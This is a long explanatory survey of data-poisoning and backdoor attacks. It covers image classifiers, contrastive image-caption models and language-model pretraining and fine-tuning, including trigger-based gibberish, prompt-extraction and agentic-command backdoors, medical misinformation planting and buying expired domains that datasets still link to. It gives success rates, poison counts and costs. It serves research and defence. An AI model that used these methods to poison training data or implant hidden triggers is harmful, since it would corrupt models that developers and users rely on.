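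With 75 such images (0.15% of the training set), the backdoor worked more than half the time for five of the ten classes. A fainter, less suspicious trigger needed about 300 images. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, as developers commonly do, made a trigger in one corner nearly useless. Repeating the pattern in all four corners solved this, and the attack then worked better with cropping and flipping than without.

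In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's network design and training method and has the same kind of data. They don't need the victim's parameters, because the separate model stands in for the victim's. Turner and colleagues also tested an attacker who used a different network design and images from another dataset. This attack was weaker but still clearly more effective than adding triggers to unaltered images.

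Attackers who can't choose the labels are at less of a disadvantage when people label the images than when a classifier does. An honest human annotator would probably give these images the same labels that the attacker supplies, in which case controlling the labels adds little. A classifier might label them differently, because both attacks alter images so that a neural network misreads them. Shafahi and colleagues note that a clean model would put their poison images in the target's class. If the developer used a similar model to label new images, the altered dog would probably enter the training set labelled as a fish, and the attack would fail.

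### Results under the same conditions

The success rates above come from different networks, datasets and limits on how far an image may change. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced several attacks in close to their original settings and then tested them under common rules. The attacker could poison 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The researchers chose targets at random, ran 100 trials of each test and used ordinary training methods, including random crops and flips.

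They also included two newer attacks. Bullseye polytope refines convex polytope by putting the target's features at the centre of the poisons' features. Gradient matching alters the poisons so that training on them pushes the network's parameters in the direction that would make it misclassify the target. The backdoor they tested was a 2018 version of the one by Turner and colleagues.

| Attack | Near-original setting | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | All layers trained from scratch |
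|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% |

No attack in the table reached a 10% success rate in transfer learning against a network the attacker had not seen. With random crops and flips alone, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%. It fell to 7% when the researchers mirrored the target image, so the attacker needs to know the exact picture the victim's model will receive. Someone who wants a camera to overlook their car usually can't predict what picture the camera will take.

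Some of the high figures originally reported also relied on poisons that were not really clean. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an image of a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable and one of an airplane covered in noise. An annotator might reject such images or label them differently.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to get 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10 misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the training set and made eight attempts per image-class pair. Overall, 79% of attempts succeeded. The attack worked every time for 59% of the pairs, but in fewer than 40% of attempts for another 17%.

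This average is three times the 26% in the earlier benchmark, although the attack and the poisoning rate are the same. Part of the gap probably comes from what the attacker knows. Xu and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the network design and the training procedure. The benchmark averaged results over three network designs, and the attacker had only one of them.

To predict which targets are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained clean networks many times and recorded how often each test image got its correct label during training:

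EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (M × N)

An image's ergodic prediction accuracy is the fraction of times the model classifies it correctly over M training runs, each with N passes through the data. With 100 runs of 40 passes, an image classified correctly 3,600 times out of 4,000 has a score of 0.9. Among airplanes, gradient matching succeeded in 47% of attempts on the 50 images with the highest scores and 94% on the 50 with the lowest. Feature collision, tested in transfer learning, succeeded on 1.2% of high-scoring targets and 28.4% of low-scoring ones.

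Adding more poison did not remove the difference between easy and hard targets. In one test on ten hard targets, increasing the poisoned share from 1% to 5% raised the success rate only from 64% to 73%. Attacks on ten easy targets still succeeded 70% of the time with a poisoned share of 0.1%. An attacker who would accept any of many errors can pick an easy target, but one who needs a particular image misclassified may have to attack a hard one. The score did not predict vulnerability consistently on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and fewer images per class, so it may not be reliable on larger problems.

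### Training without annotators

All of these attacks assume that each training image gets a class label. Labelling the ImageNet image collection cost an estimated several million dollars, and developers who train on web data often avoid that expense.

Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. The model trains on the labelled images, predicts labels for the others, and then trains on its own predictions. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed how an attacker who can add only unlabelled images can influence those predictions.

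The attacker starts with a labelled image x′ that already belongs to the class they want, and a target x* that doesn't. They add a series of blends of the two to the unlabelled data:

x_α = (1 − α)x′ + αx*

The blended image is the labelled image x′ at α = 0, an equal mixture of x′ and the target at α = 0.5, and the target at α = 1. The model first learns the label of x′. The next image in the series is almost identical, so the model predicts the same label for it and soon treats that prediction as a known label. This repeats along the series until the target receives the wrong label. Adding the target alone does not work, because the model would probably label it correctly.

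Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled images was enough for the attack to succeed in many settings, while a leading clean-label attack needed to poison about 1% of the labelled data. The attacker needs to know at least one labelled image, which is easy if the labelled set is public. Carlini found that more accurate training methods were more vulnerable, since they are better at spreading labels from one image to its neighbours. A person could review the unlabelled images, but avoiding that work is the reason for using them. In his tests, one automated defence perfectly separated poisoned images from clean ones by tracking how the model's predictions changed during training.

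Captions give the attacker more direct control. Models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from pairs of images and captions from the web. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for the caption. Training moves the embeddings of a real pair closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a picture, the model compares its embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

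Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, considered an attacker who supplies both the image and its caption, as the owner of a web page can. The attacker pairs the target image with several captions about an unrelated subject, such as basketball. These would be blatantly wrong labels in a labelled dataset, but no person reviews them. Automated cleaning removes exact duplicates and obvious noise, but the researchers argue that an attacker can get around it with small changes.

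With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, 40% of the trained models gave the target image the label the attacker wanted, out of 1,000 possible labels. With 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million, 20% did. A backdoor that had to work on any image with the trigger needed more poisoned pairs, and reached 50% success with 0.01% of the pairs, or about 300. Earlier clean-label attacks required poisoning roughly 1% of the data, which would have meant changing about a million images in CLIP's training data.

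A caption still gives the attacker less control than a class label. Training can bring a mismatched pair together by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, which is what the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's embedding towards the image's. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions because changing one image's embedding is easier than changing the embeddings of all the captions. The attacker also cannot control how someone later uses the model to classify images.

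Checking labels is of little use as a defence here. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) argues that defences have to examine the embeddings, because the poison takes effect there.

### Text that supplies its own answers

In language-model pretraining, whoever writes a document controls both the inputs and the answers. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training reduces the loss

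L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs from the second token to the last, and p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives the next token a probability of 1%, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss. At 50%, it adds only 0.7. In the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931", the first four words are an input and "1931" is the correct answer, whenever the bridge really opened.

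The distinction between clean and dirty labels therefore hardly applies to this kind of text. A false statement resembles a wrong label, but an inspector would have to know the facts to detect it, rather than just compare the input with the answer. A harmful association might not involve a false statement.

An attacker who writes the answer into a poisoned document can't be sure the finished model will give it, because people will use the model in conversations that look nothing like that document. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested two ways of dealing with this, for an attacker who doesn't know the model's design, how it splits text into tokens, or the format of its conversations. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and performed a harmful action. Others, such as apparently routine technical notes, stated in ordinary prose that the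 trigger called for that action.

The prose documents usually worked better after clean post-training, although they contained no conversation for the model to copy. The kind of trigger also mattered a great deal. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data let an ordinary-looking trigger produce the action at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test prompts, compared with about 10% for a string of rare symbols.

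### Indirect text poisoning

In both kinds of document, the harmful response appears somewhere in the training data, so a developer who knew what to look for could find it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a response that appeared nowhere in the training data. They wanted to let a dataset's owner detect whether someone had trained on it, but they note that attackers could use the same method.

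The owner chooses a secret prompt s and a secret response r, both made of random tokens. Training a model directly on the two together would change its parameters in a certain direction, given by the gradient of the loss. The owner searches for a different text z that would change the parameters in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos(∇[−log p(r | s)], ∇[−log p(z)])

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The same gradient matching is used against image classifiers, but it is harder with text because a token can only be swapped for another token, while a pixel can change by a tiny amount. The method therefore works with probabilities over all possible tokens during the search and picks actual tokens at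 the end.

Bouaziz and colleagues inserted these texts into the training data and trained new models from scratch. They counted a success when a token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely tokens at that point. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, this happens by chance about 0.04% of the time. For their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens produced enough successes that the probability of a coincidence was below 1 in 10⁵⁵. This is very strong evidence that the model trained on the dataset, but an attacker would usually want more control, because a token among the 20 most likely may not be the one the model outputs.

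Leaving out the response also removes much of the advantage of writing plain text. The attacker has to know the victim's tokenizer and network design, and train a language model to calculate the gradients. Poisons made with a model of one size worked on models of other sizes, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not test other tokenizers. The texts are also strings of unrelated word fragments. A standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, so a pipeline like the one behind Olmo 3, which drops the lowest-rated web pages, would probably discard them before training.

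## Whether poisoning takes a share of the data or a fixed number of documents

Researchers usually report the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. If attackers need a fixed percentage, developers gain some protection by training on more data, because attackers must plant more documents as the dataset grows. That protection disappears if attackers need only a fixed number of documents. A bigger dataset may even help them, since it includes more sites where someone could plant text.

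To find out whether poisoning takes a share of the data or a fixed number of documents, researchers have to change the size of the dataset and see whether the attack keeps working with the same percentage of poisoned samples or the same number. An experiment at a single size can't distinguish the two, because poisoning 1% of a 100,000-sample dataset is the same attack as poisoning 1,000 of its samples.

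### Attacks that assume a share

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained language models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of poisoned web text. The attacker could insert text at random positions, up to 0.1% of the tokens (100 million), but did not know the models' design or tokenizer and had no control over post-training. Because the attacker would not know the target model's chat format, the poison consisted of conversations in the formats of five other chat models. The researchers then post-trained every model on clean data, first fine-tuning it on helpful and safe answers and then applying preference tuning.

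They tested four attacks separately. In the first, which they call denial of service, a trigger makes the model write gibberish. The attack still worked after post-training, on up to 100% of prompts, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. In the second, a trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, the trigger revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written extraction request did in unpoisoned models.

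The third attack, a trigger for complying with harmful requests, did not persist through post-training. The poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggested that their models, which trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, might have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

The fourth attack had no trigger. Its poison always favoured one side in 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did on new questions about the same pairs. The test was lenient because it counted the attack as a success whenever the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative, even though the model might not give that answer in a conversation.

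Zhang and colleagues repeated only their strongest attack, the gibberish attack, to find the minimum amount of poison it needed. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always 1 million tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether a larger dataset would need more poisoned tokens.

Planting false medical information is another attack without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of the Pile, a popular collection of training text, with misinformation written by a language model. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of these fields. The resulting models made more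 errors on the targeted topics and produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

The researchers then looked for the smallest amount that still did harm. They replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate, according to a passage from the study quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

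Alber and colleagues extrapolated from this result to LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. In a passage quoted by TechSpot, they estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles costing less than US$100. The calculation assumes that the attacker must poison a constant share of the data, so a dataset 20 times larger requires 20 times as many articles. If the attack instead required a fixed number of articles, 2,000 articles and US$5 would be enough.

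Either sum is small, but it covers only writing the articles. It leaves out the work of placing them on websites and doesn't account for articles lost during collection and filtering. Placing 40,000 articles is presumably much harder than placing 2,000. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that the researchers also showed how someone could hide fake articles on websites with invisible code.

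### Success with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and varied the amount of clean data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 randomly scattered poisoned documents in turn, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

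The attack again aimed to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of a short piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to hold conversations.

Their measure was perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is calculated from the same loss that pretraining reduces:

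perplexity = exp(loss / number of tokens)

Perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 10%, and 100 if every token has a probability of 1%. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They judged that an increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded and the attack had succeeded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. With 500, it also worked, and models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

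The extra runs with half and double the clean data gave similar results, even though the clean data grew fourfold between them and the model stayed the same. This helps to rule out a coincidence that could occur when model and dataset grow together. Larger models may learn more from each example, and more clean data may weaken the poison, so the two effects could cancel.

The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained

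250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000, or about 0.00016%, were poisoned. Poisoning 0.1% of the same corpus would take 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many, or roughly 155,000 documents at 1,680 tokens each.

| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
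| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The result is also compatible with the earlier gibberish experiment. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect at 1 million poisoned tokens and above, but tested no amounts between 100,000 and 1 million. The 420,000 tokens that worked here fall within that gap. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different poisoned documents, and Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training.

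Davies and Gal (2025), two of the co-authors, wrote in a short announcement that 250 documents could be enough "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments support this only up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times the largest corpus in the study. The 420,000 tokens in those 250 documents would be about 0.000007% of a corpus that size. Nothing in the trend suggests that the attack would stop working at that scale, but the study didn't test it.

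### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Models easily learn to produce gibberish, so Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with poisoned data. They varied the share of poisoned samples in each affected batch and how often such batches appeared, which gave poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on.

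Spreading the poisoned samples over more batches made the attack somewhat more efficient. A model updates its parameters once per batch, so 100 poisoned samples in one batch influence one update, while the same samples spread over ten batches influence ten. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of these poisoned updates to learn the behaviour. An outside attacker can't choose the batches, but random shuffling spreads the samples out anyway.

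Another test compared copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training. All three learned to switch languages from about four batches of pure poison, so the amount of earlier clean training hardly mattered. But four batches contain about 4,100 samples, so the figure of 250 applies to one behaviour and one way of mixing in the poison, and other attacks may need a different number.

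The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For each poisoned sample, they also included a harmful question without the trigger, paired with a refusal. Increasing the unrelated, harmless instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely weakened the backdoor. The refusals did not increase with it, so the test does not show what would happen if a developer added many more refusals.

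When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the language-switching attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Fifty samples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. Training settings made more difference than dataset size. With 1,000 samples, raising the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned samples needed from 90 to 20.

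The word "near-constant" in the paper's title allows for slight growth. For the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned samples. For 80% success, the formula gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. The dataset grows a hundredfold and the required poison by about an eighth. The researchers warn that small changes to the data or to the fitting method can produce a different equation, so it is safer to use this formula within the range they tested than to extend it to trillions of tokens.

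### What later clean training does

Poison scattered through a dataset keeps appearing until training ends. If training continues on clean data alone, the backdoor fades. In the Pythia experiments it faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, even when the attack's success rate had started near 100% in every version. In the Llama experiments, the researchers put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and the success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean samples.

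Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues took models with the language-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples brought the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and 2,000 examples brought Pythia's almost to zero.

None of the 72 models went through realistic post-training, and the researchers wrote that they had not demonstrated a complete attack on a deployed chatbot. They also did not determine whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor that survived post-training used at least 1 million poisoned tokens, more than twice as many as the 250 documents contained.

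### Harder behaviours take more poison

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests both open points. Its backdoor must make the model produce a specific harmful command after full post-training, and success again means at least one such response in 32 attempts.

With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs, on models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. That rate rose to 20% in one run when poison made up 0.1% of tokens, or about 500,000 documents.

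These results limit what an attacker can expect from 250 documents, but they don't contradict the earlier experiment. The documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the poison that Souly and colleagues used. The attack still almost always failed with 2,500 documents, which contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the gibberish experiment. The behaviour and the post-training therefore seem to matter as well as the amount of text.

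The same experiments give little evidence on whether count or rate matters for harder behaviours. With 50,000 documents, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The count was the same for all three and the poisoning rate was highest in the smallest, so neither explains this pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, and at a poisoning rate of 0.1% the largest model's results varied between 3.8% and 20.0% across runs.

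Model size had a clearer effect in these tests, with larger models learning more from the same poison. At 0.1% poison, the ordinary-looking trigger worked on 93% of prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest, although all three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

The difficulty of a fine-tuning attack also depends on the output the attacker wants. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on instruction-tuned models, reports that longer target outputs are harder to implant. With only 10 poisoned samples, models could generalise to years or locations as a category, but they generalised less well to people's names, which are far more varied.

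### Why the count may matter for backdoors

A plausible explanation is that clean text contains no evidence against a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a string that nobody writes by accident, and 250 poisoned documents each contain it followed by gibberish. Gibberish then follows the trigger every time it appears in the training data. Adding a billion clean documents doesn't change this, because none of them contains the trigger.

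When an attacker plants a false claim about a familiar subject, some clean documents will contradict it, and a larger corpus contains more of them. Suppose 250 poisoned documents make the false claim and one in every 100,000 clean documents contradicts it. A corpus of 10 million clean documents contains 100 contradictions, so the false claim makes up 250/350, or about 71%, of the relevant statements. A corpus of 1 billion contains 10,000 contradictions, and the false claim's share falls to 250/10,250, or about 2.4%. To keep the same share, the attacker has to add poisoned documents in proportion to the corpus's growth.

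The relevant share is therefore the poison's share of text on the same subject, which can be much larger than its share of the whole corpus. The 60 medical topics appeared in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents, according to TechSpot. If those documents were of average length and divided evenly among the topics, each topic would have about 75 million tokens out of every 100 billion. One million tokens of misinformation added to one topic would then make up about 1.3% of its text, but only 0.001% of all the tokens. This rough estimate may help explain how such a small overall rate could have a measurable effect. Similarly, the few images used in the face-recognition attack by Chen and colleagues were a tiny share of the dataset but a larger share of one person's pictures.

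The explanation doesn't account for why 100 poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor. If only the pattern in the examples mattered, one document would be enough, since gibberish would still follow the trigger every time. A model probably needs repeated updates to learn an association. The explanation also doesn't account for backdoors fading during clean training that never includes the trigger. The same parameters handle triggered and ordinary text, so updates for ordinary text can gradually disturb the backdoor.

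Not all backdoors necessarily follow the pattern. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a trigger that works on harmful requests in general. That threshold is high, but Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work on post-training attacks, including this experiment, did not measure how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

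### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers, but a model can pass on traits to a copy of itself through such data. A copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then fine-tuned a new copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users. This copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

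Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned examples. The model can attribute the German trait to the number task, which then has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so the name becomes the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

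L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its behaviour. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to about 0.76. With 500 poisoned examples, the same clean data gives only about 0.25, and more clean data can't raise it further.

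The experiments also showed that the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, the main model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor. When poisoned examples were so rare that an average batch contained less than one, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor.

A simple image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When they tested the patch on other digits, it made the classifier answer 7 for 9.8% of them. This rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4. Adding the same number of clean images of other digits lowered the figure to 6.2%.

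These results support the idea that text without the trigger is not evidence against the backdoor. They also show that the kind of clean data matters, since the model in the number experiment produced no German when general instruction data replaced the clean lists. Clarke and colleagues only fine-tuned small models, and they mostly studied effects that the poison could barely produce alone. Most of a web corpus is unrelated to any particular poisoned document, so their results don't show that a larger pretraining corpus would strengthen an attack.

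### Loss of general quality

If the explanation is right, damage to a model's ordinary performance should depend on the rate, because corrupted text competes with clean text throughout the dataset. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. They trained poisoned and clean models with the same design, number of tokens and training schedule, and compared their perplexity on clean text:

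Δ(ε) = perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model − 1

The results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where ε is the share of poisoned tokens and Δ is the percentage increase in perplexity over the clean model. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 5%. The exponent a was not a whole number, and both C and a changed with model size and training length. The poisoning rates were higher than in backdoor studies because the researchers wanted to measure general damage.

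Under this law, a small share of poisoned data does a small amount of harm, and there is no threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents. The exponent a determines how fast the harm shrinks as the share gets smaller. If a is 2, poisoning a tenth as much of the data does a hundredth of the damage.

Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent should normally be 2. If the training objective changes smoothly with ε, a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Near its minimum, the clean loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so the damage is proportional to ε², and a fractional exponent must have another cause.

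They proposed that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of these examples loses some of that information, but giving them full weight also gives poison more influence. The best compromise changes with the poisoning rate, which can produce a fractional exponent. In their simplified linear model, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful for the number of parameters. A larger q means that extreme examples are rarer. For q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth of its size would reduce the damage by a factor of about 16 in the first case and about 460 in the second. The researchers present the model's link to real language models as a hypothesis.

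The power law fits the explanation but does not settle the question, because each comparison trained both models on the same number of tokens, so doubling the poisoning rate also doubled the number of poisoned documents. The law also changed during training, so the rate alone does not determine the damage.

A stronger reason to expect a rate comes from the training objective itself. With plenty of data, a model minimises

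(1 − ε) × (loss on clean text) + ε × (loss on poisoned text)

This expression contains the poisoned share but not the size of the dataset. However, if a backdoor's trigger never appears in clean text, the first term contributes nothing for inputs with that trigger, so the attacker's response remains the best prediction at any ε above zero. The model only needs enough poisoned examples to learn that response.

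If the explanation is right, an attacker planting false claims without a trigger would need closer to 40,000 articles, the constant-rate estimate, than 2,000. Researchers could check this by planting the same 2,000 vaccine articles in corpora of several sizes and measuring whether the harm shrinks as the amount of clean medical text grows.

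## Buying expired domains that datasets still point to

A few hundred or a few thousand poisoned samples can be enough for some attacks, but an outsider has to get them into someone's training data. One way is split-view poisoning, in which the attacker changes the content at a web address listed in a dataset after the dataset's makers have looked at it. Carlini and colleagues measured how much control over such addresses was for sale in 2022 and 2023, and what it cost.

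### How a stranger takes over an image address

Nobody owns a domain name permanently. The holder leases it and must keep renewing the lease, which makes the following sequence possible:

1. A dataset's makers find a photograph of an apple on a small website. They put its address and caption in their index, but they do not distribute the photograph.
2. The website's owner stops paying for the domain, and the registration lapses.
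3. A stranger registers the domain and sets up a server that returns a different picture at the old address.
4. Someone downloads the dataset. Their program requests the address, receives the new picture and saves it with the old caption.

The stranger doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the third step includes the new picture for as long as the stranger keeps the domain. People who downloaded the dataset earlier are unaffected.

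This attacker needs no inside knowledge and no help from the people who build, distribute or download the dataset. Because the captions and the list of addresses are fixed, the attacker can choose only which of the available domains to buy. Carlini and colleagues left out other ways to change an image, such as breaking into a website, pressuring its owner or tampering with unencrypted traffic. These would let an attacker control images at more addresses than the study counted.

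Criminals already use expired domains in this way against other targets. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, a 2025 study of websites that load material from other people's servers, cites a campaign that registered the lapsed domain of an analytics service discontinued in 2014. The attackers served code from it that steals card details, and the campaign still affected more than 40 online shops. In *Echoes of the Past*, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026) built a system to find malicious re-registered domains in companies' network traffic, because ordinary users can't easily see that a domain has changed hands.

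### How much of each dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues checked whether each domain had expired by looking it up in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns a domain name into a server's numerical address. They ran the lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned a "does not exist" response.

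An expired domain also had to be buyable, meaning that at least one registrar offered it for sale in August 2022. The study excluded names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from squatters is often slow and expensive. It then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would cover.

| Dataset | Released | Listed images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
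|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |

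The last column is the buyable share multiplied by the dataset's size. The paper's text says this share ranges from 0.02% to 0.79% across its ten original datasets, which doesn't quite match its table, so small differences between rows mean little.

Older datasets have a larger share of their samples on expired domains, because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but newer datasets have more such samples in total. The total matters more if an attack needs a fixed number of samples. An attacker with $1,000 can buy control of many more samples in LAION-400M than in FaceScrub, even though they make up a smaller percentage of the dataset.

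An attacker with a smaller budget can also control many images by buying the cheapest domains first. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. With $1,000, the average cost per image rises to about half a cent.

A dataset can be vulnerable to this attack on the day it is released. COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, and Carlini and colleagues checked it that day. An attacker could already have bought expired domains accounting for 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total. The dataset's makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image links, so some of the earliest domains had expired before release.

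The share of dead links in a dataset is a poor guide to this risk, because an attacker can't buy the domain if the image is missing from a website that still works. By 2023, about 12% of the original CC-3M images were no longer online, but the earlier check had found only about 1% on expired domains.

### Who still downloads the lists

Buying a domain years after a dataset's release helps an attacker only if people still download the images instead of reusing old copies. To test whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the ten original datasets, choosing the three buyable domains with the most images and three at random. They logged every request and answered each image request with a "not found" error, so they did not poison anyone's data.

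The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search crawlers and other visitors. The researchers counted an internet address as having downloaded a dataset only if it passed two tests:

- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six.
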